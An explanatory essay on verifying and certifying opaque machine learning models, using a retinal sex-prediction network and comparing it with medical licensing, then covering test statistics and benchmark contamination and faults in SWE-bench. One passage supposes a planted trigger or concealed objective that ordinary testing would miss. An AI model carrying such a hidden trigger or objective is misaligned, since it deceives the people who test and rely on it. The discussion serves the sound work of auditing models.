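# Verifying and certifying the knowledge held in opaque learned models

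## What it means for a model to hold knowledge it cannot explain

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions that someone wrote. Many such models are opaque, meaning that people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons for an output from the model's design. They range from narrow predictors, which answer a single question, through game-playing programs to large language models, which generate text on almost any subject. Verifying an opaque model means checking a stated claim about it against evidence. Certifying it also requires a responsible body to state formally that the model meets a standard for a stated use. Societies already certify doctors, pilots and other experts in a similar way, though these experts often cannot explain how they reach a judgement either.

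Even ophthalmologists cannot readily tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a neural network (many layers of simple arithmetic) to do so, using 173,819 photographs from 84,743 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study that also records each participant's sex. On 1,287 photographs from other participants, the network's prediction matched the recorded sex 86.5% of the time. The doctors on the team did not give the network a rule for distinguishing male from female eyes because they did not know of one.

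Models' ability to tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph came to notice in 2017, when Poplin and colleagues, in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97 for models trained on data from 284,335 patients. The AUC here is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen photograph of a man's eye a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen photograph of a woman's. Guessing yields 0.5. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, gave 26 ophthalmologists the same task, with 100 pairs of photographs each. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right, which is statistically no better than guessing. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different photographs, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between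 0.52 and 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97. In 2021, Korot and colleagues reached 0.93 with about a tenth as many photographs, which removes most of the doubt, although both their team and Poplin's drew on UK Biobank.

### Tacit knowledge, in people and in weights

People, too, often know things they cannot explain. Almost anyone can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to describe the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth that makes this possible. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, meaning that people show it in what they do but cannot fully state it. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the problem this causes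 for automation. A programmer has to spell out the steps of a task, but no one can state the steps for many of the tasks that people do well.

The builders of expert systems, the leading approach to artificial intelligence in the 1980s, interviewed specialists and wrote their answers down as if-then rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) recounts that these rules captured only the shallowest and most regular layer of what the specialists knew.

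Training skips the interview. A single unit in a neural network takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before it and computes

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where $f$ is a simple fixed function (a common choice turns negative totals into zero). The multipliers $w$, together with the constant $b$, are the network's weights. For each training photograph, the training procedure compares the network's output with the correct label, works out for every weight which direction would have reduced the error, and nudges the weight that way. After many passes the procedure stops and the weights stay as they are. The values $a$ are the activations, and the network computes a fresh set of them for every photograph. Whatever the model has learned about eyes in general therefore lies in the weights, and its handling of one particular eye lies in the activations. Neither contains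 a sentence of the form "thick vessels, therefore male".

Someone who can only submit photographs and read the answers has black-box access to the model. White-box access adds the weights and activations, which allow experiments that are impossible from outside. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes an experiment that Meng and colleagues ran on language models in 2022. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" correctly, then restored activations step by step to find which ones brought the right answer back. The search led them to certain middle layers, where they rewrote weights so that the model placed the tower in a different city. The change carried over to reworded prompts.

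### The word "knowledge"

Budding uses that experiment to argue that language models can have knowledge in a specific, limited sense she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, as expert systems do. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match it. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform both to "pointy ears mean cat" and to "slitted pupils mean cat", and its answers on ordinary pictures will not show which rule, if either, describes its internal processing. Davies puts tacit knowledge between these extremes. It requires a single internal structure that helps produce the system's answers in all the cases a rule covers, so that altering the structure alters all those answers together. In a network that had memorised its answers one by one, the same kind of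 alteration would change only one answer.

Davies himself denied that neural networks could qualify, because a network's internal pattern for a word like "coffee" shifts with the words around it, leaving nothing fixed for a common structure to act on. Budding replies that in current language models the patterns for similar inputs lie close together, and that this is enough. A sceptic would question this looser requirement, and Budding calls the evidence preliminary. On this definition, the retinal scores alone establish only conformity, because they come from black-box tests.

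Many philosophers would add that knowledge requires belief, and perhaps concepts. Budding leaves that dispute open, and verification can proceed without settling it. Polanyi's looser sense of knowledge, a skill that its holder can demonstrate but not fully put into words, fits the retinal model well enough and does not require the model to have beliefs about eyes.

### Why the reasons are out of reach

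The term "black box" covers several different obstacles to understanding a system. In *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, the reader's lack of technical skill, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) frames secrecy as the question of whether the algorithm is proprietary.

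The retinal model shows something of each. Google's automated platform chose the network's architecture and settings, and Korot and colleagues list their lack of insight into those choices as a limitation. This affects the user much as a trade secret would, though it isn't quite one. The team also built the model without writing any code, and a clinician with no technical training could do little with a file of weights. Disclosure would reveal the architecture, and a hired engineer would supply the missing skill. But the engineer would still have millions of numbers to interpret, hardly any of which correspond on their own to a blood vessel or anything else an eye doctor could name.

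Cheng argues that this remaining obstacle is hard to overcome because human concepts and rules are discrete, while the quantities in a network vary continuously and all depend on one another, so any translation into rules loses something. That much is plausible. Cheng also claims that the valuable abilities of a language model are precisely the ones that no rules can capture. For the proof, Cheng supposes that human-readable rules fully describe the model. Those rules would amount to an expert system, but expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such rules exist.

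The argument infers too much from the failure of expert systems. That failure shows that people could not produce good enough rules by interviewing specialists. It is much weaker evidence against readable rules in general, including ones that researchers might extract from a trained network.

Cheng extends the thesis to any system that learns high-dimensional skills through continuously coupled parameters, but the retina is a difficult case for it. Delavari and colleagues trained a network on only 3,306 photographs, used visualisations of it to identify possible differences between male and female eyes, and confirmed five of them on new photographs (men's retinal vessels have more branches, for example). After about fifteen minutes of teaching and practice, their 26 ophthalmologists improved in accuracy from 51.6% to 65.9%. That is close to their network's AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73, though well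 below 0.97. The paper cites a similar finding about sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job that supposedly takes years to learn. Novices who were told one distinguishing feature soon matched the professionals. Some of the knowledge that seemed impossible to explain could therefore be explained, but nobody has shown how much of the 0.97 performance could be put into words.

### Five claims an outsider may want checked

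A patient, a hospital and a regulator may all ask whether a model "works" and mean different things by it. At least five claims can hide behind the question:

1. This answer is right.
2. The model is competent in this domain, meaning that it is right often enough across a stated range of cases.
3. The model is right for a sound reason, and not because of some feature that happens to go along with the right answer in the test data.
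4. The model knows when it is likely to be wrong, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
5. The model lacks some hidden property, such as a concealed objective or a planted trigger.

Evidence for one of these need not support another, as the retinal model shows.

In one of the test photographs, the participant's recorded sex and genetic sex differed. The model's answer matched the genetic sex but not the recorded sex, so Korot and colleagues had to count it as an error. Whether the answer was right depends on which of the two the model should predict, and that can't be decided from an accuracy figure. The match is also little evidence of competence, since a random guess would have matched the genetic sex half the time. Nor can we tell from the model's overall accuracy whether its answer for a particular patient is right. An accuracy of 86.5% means that roughly one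 answer in seven was wrong, but it doesn't help identify which ones.

A model's competence depends on the population it is used on. When the team tried the model on 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London eye hospital with many seriously ill patients and a different camera, accuracy fell to 78.6%. It was 85.4%, almost as good as before, in the 144 eyes with a healthy fovea (the small central area of sharpest vision), but 69.4% in the 108 with disease there. A doctor who trusted the original figure would have expected about 15 errors among those 108 eyes, but the model made 33. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population, not far short of the UK Biobank number, and reached an AUC of only 0.80. The two projects differ in other ways too, but performance clearly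 depends on more than the amount of data.

None of these scores shows why the model is right. Some eye diseases may be more common in one sex, so a network could learn to spot the disease and infer the sex from it. Delavari and colleagues excluded every diseased eye from their training data to prevent this. Heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the output, highlight the optic nerve and the main vessels, and the drop in accuracy on diseased eyes suggests that the fovea matters too. But Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, caution that such maps do not establish which features within a region the model uses. People can use the five confirmed differences between male and female eyes, but this does not prove that the network uses them. *Association between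 fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in 2026, still describes the responsible features as elusive, and compares the situation to chess and Go programs that find the best move for reasons that remain unclear.

The difficulty takes another form with language models because they give reasons when asked. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists turning implicit ideas into explicit language as one of their uses. But the model generates these reasons from the same weights as the original answer, and someone still has to check whether they describe the computation behind that answer.

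A model's confidence also needs its own evidence, because the AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks the photographs. Taking the square root of every score between 0 and 1 turns 0.04 into 0.2 and 0.81 into 0.9 but keeps the order the same, so an AUC of 0.93 stays 0.93. The stated confidences change, however, and the old and new sets cannot both match the true rates. A doctor at Moorfields would want the model's confidence to fall to around 69% on the diseased eyes, as its accuracy does, but neither the AUC nor the accuracy shows whether that happens.

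A claim that a model lacks a hidden property is a claim about inputs that nobody has tried. If someone had tampered with the training so that a tiny mark in the corner of a photograph reversed the answer, the model could still score the same on 1,287 unmarked photographs as one that had not been tampered with. Even an accidental fault that affects one photograph in 10,000 at random would have about an 88% chance, $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{1287}$, of not appearing in a sample of that size. The tester also has to think of the property before looking for it. Before 2017, few eye specialists would have thought to ask whether a program for diagnosing eye disease was also picking up the patient's sex, since none of them could see it in the picture.

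## How human experts are certified when they cannot explain their judgement

A hospital that hires a doctor is in much the same position as one that buys the retinal model. It wants to rely on judgements that the doctor may not be able to explain, and it has no way to inspect the knowledge behind them. Medicine's answer is to gather indirect evidence about the person, from medical school to retirement. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, the process runs roughly like this:

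| Step | What happens | What it should detect |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited training | Inspectors approve medical schools and hospital training programmes | Programmes that turn out unprepared doctors |
| Licensing examination | Students sit the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) | Gaps in medical knowledge and in applying it |
| Supervised practice | Senior doctors watch and rate the new doctor, usually for three years or more | Weaknesses that show only with real patients, such as calling for help too late |
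| Licence | A state medical board checks the doctor's record and grants permission to practise | False or missing qualifications, and trouble in another state |
| Hospital privileges | A hospital lists the procedures the doctor may carry out there | Good doctors working outside what they have learned |
| Board certification and recertification | A specialty board examines the doctor, then tests again at intervals | Weak specialist knowledge, and knowledge that has faded or gone out of date |
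| Complaints and discipline | The state board investigates and can restrict or withdraw the licence | Dangerous or dishonest practice that the earlier steps missed |
| Liability | An injured patient sues, and the doctor's insurer pays if the claim succeeds | Careless harm in a particular case |

An American medical licence generally covers every branch of medicine in law. Hospital committees set narrower limits, such as whether a given surgeon may operate on spines. Board certification is officially voluntary, but hospitals increasingly required it, according to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, a critical article. It puts the average cost of maintaining certification at $23,607 over ten years for a general internist.

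### Examination scores and patient deaths

Some of the evidence for licensing examinations is close to circular. The systematic review *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* found that people who do well in medical school examinations also do well in the national ones, which could mean only that some people are good at examinations. Evidence about patient outcomes is more useful. In 2014 Norcini and colleagues reported that foreign-trained doctors with poor USMLE scores had higher patient mortality a decade later. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* described this as the only study that had linked examination results to patient outcomes.

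Norcini and a new team extended the work in 2024 to 196,881 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same records with a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. The sample held 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score (roughly the step from an average doctor to one who outscores five in six) was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, this is about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, which matters across a country but doesn't help much in choosing between two doctors. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' risk, and differences between hospitals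 for 12%.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critique on a medical blog, makes nine criticisms of the 2024 study. The most damaging is that the analysis attributes each death or recovery to a single doctor, when a hospital patient also depends on the emergency department, the consultants and whoever is on call at night. Another is that training programmes select on USMLE scores, so high scorers' patients may do better because those doctors get better training and jobs. The doctor's sex was also more strongly associated with mortality than the score was (an odds ratio of 0.82 for female doctors, against 0.95 for a higher score), and nobody would propose licensing doctors by sex. The researchers worked for the body that runs the examination, and no outside group has the scores needed to repeat the analysis. Abulela and colleagues also worked within that body.

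Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) answer part of this criticism in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* by comparing doctors within the same hospital. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients) through 455,120 hospitalisations. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the board certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000.

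Gray and colleagues also examined the ratings that supervisors gave these doctors at the end of their training, and found that they did not predict patient outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had 2.7% higher seven-day mortality than patients of low-rated ones, with an interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. This is some evidence against the view that years of watching a person at work must be a better test than a written examination. However, the interval includes a modest benefit, and supervisors can hold back or dismiss a trainee who is plainly unsafe, so the worst performers never entered the sample. Examinations also exclude weak performers, since people who fail them do not practise, and Abulela and colleagues think this makes their own estimate too small.

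### Testing the same doctor again

A recertification test can measure something real without the requirement to take it improving care. The evidence that it measures something real is fairly good. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025) reported on its newer format, in which doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months, see at once whether they were right, and get a pass or fail after five years. Among more than 4,000 hospitalists, patients of the top-scoring quarter had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations. But the researchers counted deaths from the two years before the doctors started on the questions, so the scores reflect how good these doctors already were and do not show whether answering the questions made them better. The lead researcher also works for ABIM.

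The best evidence on the second point comes from a rule change. ABIM stopped granting lifelong certificates in 1990, so internists who certified in 1989 never had to renew, while those who certified in 1991 had to renew in 2001. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared 956 doctors who had to renew with 974 who did not, using hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. These admissions rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients a year among patients of doctors who had to renew, and from 37.0 to 61.4 among patients of those who did not. After adjustment, the increases differed by 0.1 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.9. Annual costs grew by $167 less per patient in the group that had to renew, so the requirement may have had some effect, but not on preventable admissions.

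The wider literature is no clearer. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites a count of 33 studies, of which 16 found better outcomes with recertification, 14 found no association and three found worse outcomes, but warns that the studies were too weak for firm conclusions. These tests also examine a doctor thinking alone, and *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* notes that they do not assess performance in a clinic.

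### How much discipline catches

Discipline does seem to fall on the right people more often than chance would predict. In Britain, doctors who had done poorly in postgraduate examinations were more likely to receive sanctions later. It is harder to establish how many bad doctors discipline misses, because nobody has a full list of them. *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* (2011), a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, used a partial list of 10,672 doctors in a federal database whose hospitals had restricted or removed their privileges. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them. Some of the hospital decisions may not have warranted action against a licence, but colleagues had already identified and reported these doctors.

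Lawsuits miss even more negligence. For *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio and colleagues (1991) had doctors review some 30,000 records from New York hospitals. The doctors found 280 patients injured by negligent care, of whom eight had filed a claim. The data are old, but the share who file could have risen a great deal since then and still be small. So catching incompetent doctors can't be the main way the system keeps most doctors competent.

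### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers studying expert intuition, Kahneman documenting its errors and Klein its successes among firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and if the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

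Crandall and Getchell-Reiter found in 1993 that experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections in infants before blood tests showed them. At first the nurses could not say how. When interviewed carefully about particular cases, they described a set of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. Nurses can learn such cues because infection changes how a baby looks and behaves, and test results soon show whether their judgement was right.

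Financial advisers, by contrast, get plenty of feedback, but their environment offers little to learn. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes a firm that gave him the yearly results of 25 advisers over eight years. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same ones should have tended to rank highest each year, but the average correlation between rankings in different years was 0.01. The firm had been awarding bonuses for results that came from luck, and the advisers were still confident in their skill.

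Both conditions also apply to a trained network, but the doubt is about regularity rather than feedback. Training corrects the network on every labelled photograph, which is more feedback than most doctors get. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home, for example, may never hear what happened next. But the network can only learn cues that predict the label in its training photographs, and another hospital's photographs may not contain the same cues.

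### The reasons people give

Examiners often ask a candidate to justify a diagnosis. They can compare the answer with accepted medical reasoning, but they cannot check that this reasoning produced the diagnosis. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers to pick the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In other experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same reasons that participants gave for their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not observe the causes of their judgements and instead supply a plausible reason.

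Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one whenever they saw no difference. Position would then be a side effect of how they compared quality, and they would have been right to deny that it was their reason. Choosing between identical stockings also differs greatly from diagnosis, where a doctor who follows a checklist can usually report having done so. Still, an expert's explanation is a claim that needs evidence, as is a language model's explanation of itself.

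### Testing for knowledge nobody wrote down

It is possible to test whether experts know something extra without asking them what it is. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals already have a formula for this, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine items such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Write $X$ for those nine items, $\hat{Y}$ for the doctor's decision and $Y$ for whether the patient turned out to need hospital care. If the doctor adds nothing to the nine items, then

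$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

which means that for patients with the same $X$, the doctor's decision carries no further information about the outcome.

To test this, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were alike on all nine items, then gave each pair a 50% chance of having its two decisions swapped. They repeated this shuffle 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled decisions fitted the outcomes at least as well as the real ones. If the doctors had no information beyond the nine items, the real decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the shuffled ones.

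The doctors' overall accuracy was poor. They admitted 86% of 3,617 patients, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. They caught 99% of those who needed care but admitted many who did not. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98%. But a test of 1,000 pairs of patients identical on all nine items showed that the doctors were using other information. Swapping the two decisions within a pair would have changed the number of mistakes in 44 pairs, adding mistakes in 42 and removing them in two. Such an uneven split would be very unlikely if the doctors had relied only on the nine items (p < 0.001). No algorithm restricted to those items can therefore capture everything the doctors used.

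The extra information need not be intuition. For example, blood thinners make bleeding more dangerous and the score leaves them out, but a doctor can ask the patient about them. The test also risks being circular, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge in general terms. It assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, but one of the outcomes here was an urgent procedure that only a patient in hospital could get. A different specialist decided on the procedure, and discharged patients who came back within 30 days also counted as needing care, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

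The mathematics also applies when the expert is a model rather than a human. An auditor could pair photographs of male and female eyes that match on all five of the sex differences Delavari and colleagues confirmed, then check whether the retinal model can still tell which eye is male. If it could, it would be using something other than those five differences, though the auditor still wouldn't know what it was or whether it was a sound basis for the answer.

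### Trusting a source nobody can see into

Tests of this kind judge a source by its results, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Durán argues in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that people can be justified in believing an opaque model's output without knowing how the model works inside. He builds on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. Durán judges whether a model is reliable by three kinds of "reliability indicators": sound engineering and data handling, a basis in accepted science, and acceptance by scientific and public communities after open debate.

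Durán's test case is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that this gave nobody grounds to call a stranger a criminal, since accuracy is only one indicator and no accepted science links facial features to crime. He adds that looking inside the network would not have helped, because its functions can only show how it produced the output.

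Durán's verdict on the face classifier is right, but his reasons would also have counted against a model that had found something true. In 2017 no accepted science linked the retina to a person's sex either, so the retinal model would have looked nearly as bad as the face classifier on his second indicator. The two cases differ mostly in the details of their data. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that Wu and Zhang's network had learned to detect smiles, which are more common in pictures people choose for themselves than in official ones. Looking inside the network could have helped to check that suspicion, and Durán concedes in a footnote that explanation tools might be used in this way. He also doesn't say what to do when indicators conflict. That is a serious gap, because an opaque model that has learned something new will produce strong results with no theory behind them.

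*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a practical problem for computational reliabilism. When a doctor and a model disagree, the theory seems to recommend siding with whichever is more reliable, but which one that is can depend on how finely the cases are sorted. The retinal model at Moorfields was right on 78.6% of all photographs but on only 69.4% of those showing a diseased fovea. A rival that was right 75% of the time on every kind of eye would therefore do worse than the model overall but better on eyes with a diseased fovea. The objection is sound, but it also applies to doctors, which is one reason hospitals grant privileges procedure by procedure. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses the theory more modestly, treating reliability as a defeasible reason to act on an output and relying on audits, stress tests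 and expert debate to expose mistakes over time.

Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that institutions could vouch for opaque models much as they do for human experts. A patient who cannot follow a cardiologist's reasoning is still right to defer to it, because schools and boards have approved the cardiologist and can withdraw that approval, and because independent experts tend to reach the same conclusions. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier defence of computational reliabilism, defines a process as opaque relative to a particular person at a particular time. This definition supports the obvious objection to Ross, that a cardiologist's reasoning is much less opaque to another cardiologist than to the patient, whereas a large network is opaque to everyone. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, since the neonatal nurses could not explain their judgement even to colleagues.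 The hospital still had good reason to act on it because the blood tests kept proving them right.

Ross's argument is weaker on how the institutions would earn their authority. Medical boards have a long history, while Ross grants that AI has a "short and checkered past". She tentatively suggests counting training epochs in place of years. But an epoch is one more pass through the same training data, and rereading a textbook does not give a doctor a record of treating patients. Her proposal to build several models and see whether they agree is better, provided the models are independent, and she does ask for different designs and data. Models trained on photographs from the same hospital may agree only because they learned the same quirks in those photographs.

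People also trust doctors for reasons other than board certification. A doctor has a human body and brain, has trained for years alongside other people, and can be ashamed, sued or struck off. Günther and Kasirzadeh, whom Ross cites, defend a stricter standard of transparency for algorithms than for people, and these differences are one argument for it. But long supervised training is a weaker reason for trust than it seems if supervisors' ratings cannot predict whose patients die. The threat of punishment may keep doctors careful even when boards seldom carry it out, but Localio's eight claims from 280 injuries suggest that patients benefit from it less than they imagine. A model cannot be punished, so any sanction has to fall on the people who build and use it.

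Shared biology gives examiners a basis for generalising, though it does not make anyone accurate, as the financial advisers show. A licensing examination covers only a small part of medicine, and it works as well as it does because people have long experience of how human abilities go together. Someone who recognises pneumonia in one hospital will almost certainly recognise it in the next, even on a different make of X-ray machine. Nobody had comparable experience to predict how much the retinal model's performance would drop on diseased eyes, so Korot and colleagues found out by testing it on them.

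## What a test score establishes about a model

The retinal model judged the sex of 108 people with diseased eyes at Moorfields, which the hospital had already recorded. Its answers matter only as evidence of how well it would do on other patients. Such evidence usually comes from a held-out test, in which developers set some cases aside before training and score the finished model on them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in such a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. The test score then estimates the model's score on that whole population, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates an election result.

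### The arithmetic of right and wrong answers

If a model answers $n$ independent questions and gets a share $\bar{s}$ of them right, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For 90% correct on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.0095, so the interval is 90% plus or minus 1.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

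Differences between models are often smaller than these margins. In *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 got 96.5% of questions right, with an interval from 94.2% to 98.5%. An older model, o3, got 95.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and the comparison can cancel out some of that shared variation.

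The formula fails when a model makes no mistakes, because it then gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. A different calculation works. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

as the highest error rate that the results leave plausible at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700.

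Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no events does not show that a drug is harmless. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the bound is much weaker. If only 100 of the 3,000 patients have a rare disease, the bound for those 100 is 3%.

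A perfect score on a handful of questions is weak evidence of a model's accuracy. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology* (2025) reports 100% accuracy in five categories, which contained 11, 8, 3, 2 and 1 questions. The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but an exact calculation puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at 24% for 11 correct answers out of 11 and 63% for three out of three.

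### What breaks the calculation

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, that they come from the same population as the cases of interest, and that the model stays the same.

Questions about a shared text are not independent. DROP, a reading test for language models, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong together. Miller corrects for this with a formula that, on a large test, amounts to treating each passage as a unit. Let $D_c$ be the model's total score on passage $c$, minus the total it would have got by scoring its overall average on each of that passage's questions. Then

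$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

Mistakes that come together make $D_c$ large, while unrelated right and wrong answers partly cancel out.

On real results, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. Asking the same questions again averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but reducing the uncertainty that comes from the testers' choice of questions requires new ones.

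A confidence interval also applies only to the population that supplied the test data. If the 1,287 UK Biobank photographs were independent, the interval around the retinal model's 86.5% accuracy ran from 84.6% to 88.4%. The model's accuracy on a different group of people, at Moorfields, fell well below that range even though the interval was calculated correctly.

A model can change too, since a company can update it without changing its name. Even with the same weights, different instructions can produce a different score, so a score describes the model and the prompt together. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, which law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions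 with worked answers.

### Test questions in the training data

A held-out test has to stay out of the training data, which is hard to ensure when models learn from much of the public internet. Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions get into that data. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score $0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 76\%$. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 79%, which excludes the true figure of 70%. Adding more questions with the same share memorised would only narrow the interval around 76%. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares such a model to a student who received the exam paper in advance.

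SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project and the code from before the fix. The model writes a change, and hidden tests check whether it works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of coding ability.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another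 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and another 5.1% had other faults.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show real improvement.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, which named a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked the questions, but OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too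 much. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the problems, though it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, on which the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark also. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) were found broken in a review by AI agents in which a researcher made the final judgement. Human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

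If 30% of the tasks were broken, sound tasks could have contributed at most 70 of the 80.3 points, so at least 10 points came from broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found it in 4.1%. The errors therefore ran in both directions, and we can't tell from the total score how far they cancelled out. The number of broken tasks may be higher, because both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

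### Lawyers, doctors and models in the same exam

If the questions are new to the model, the answer key is right and the sample is large, the score shows how often the model answers questions of that kind correctly. Whether it also shows that the model understands law, for example, depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability that people say it measures.

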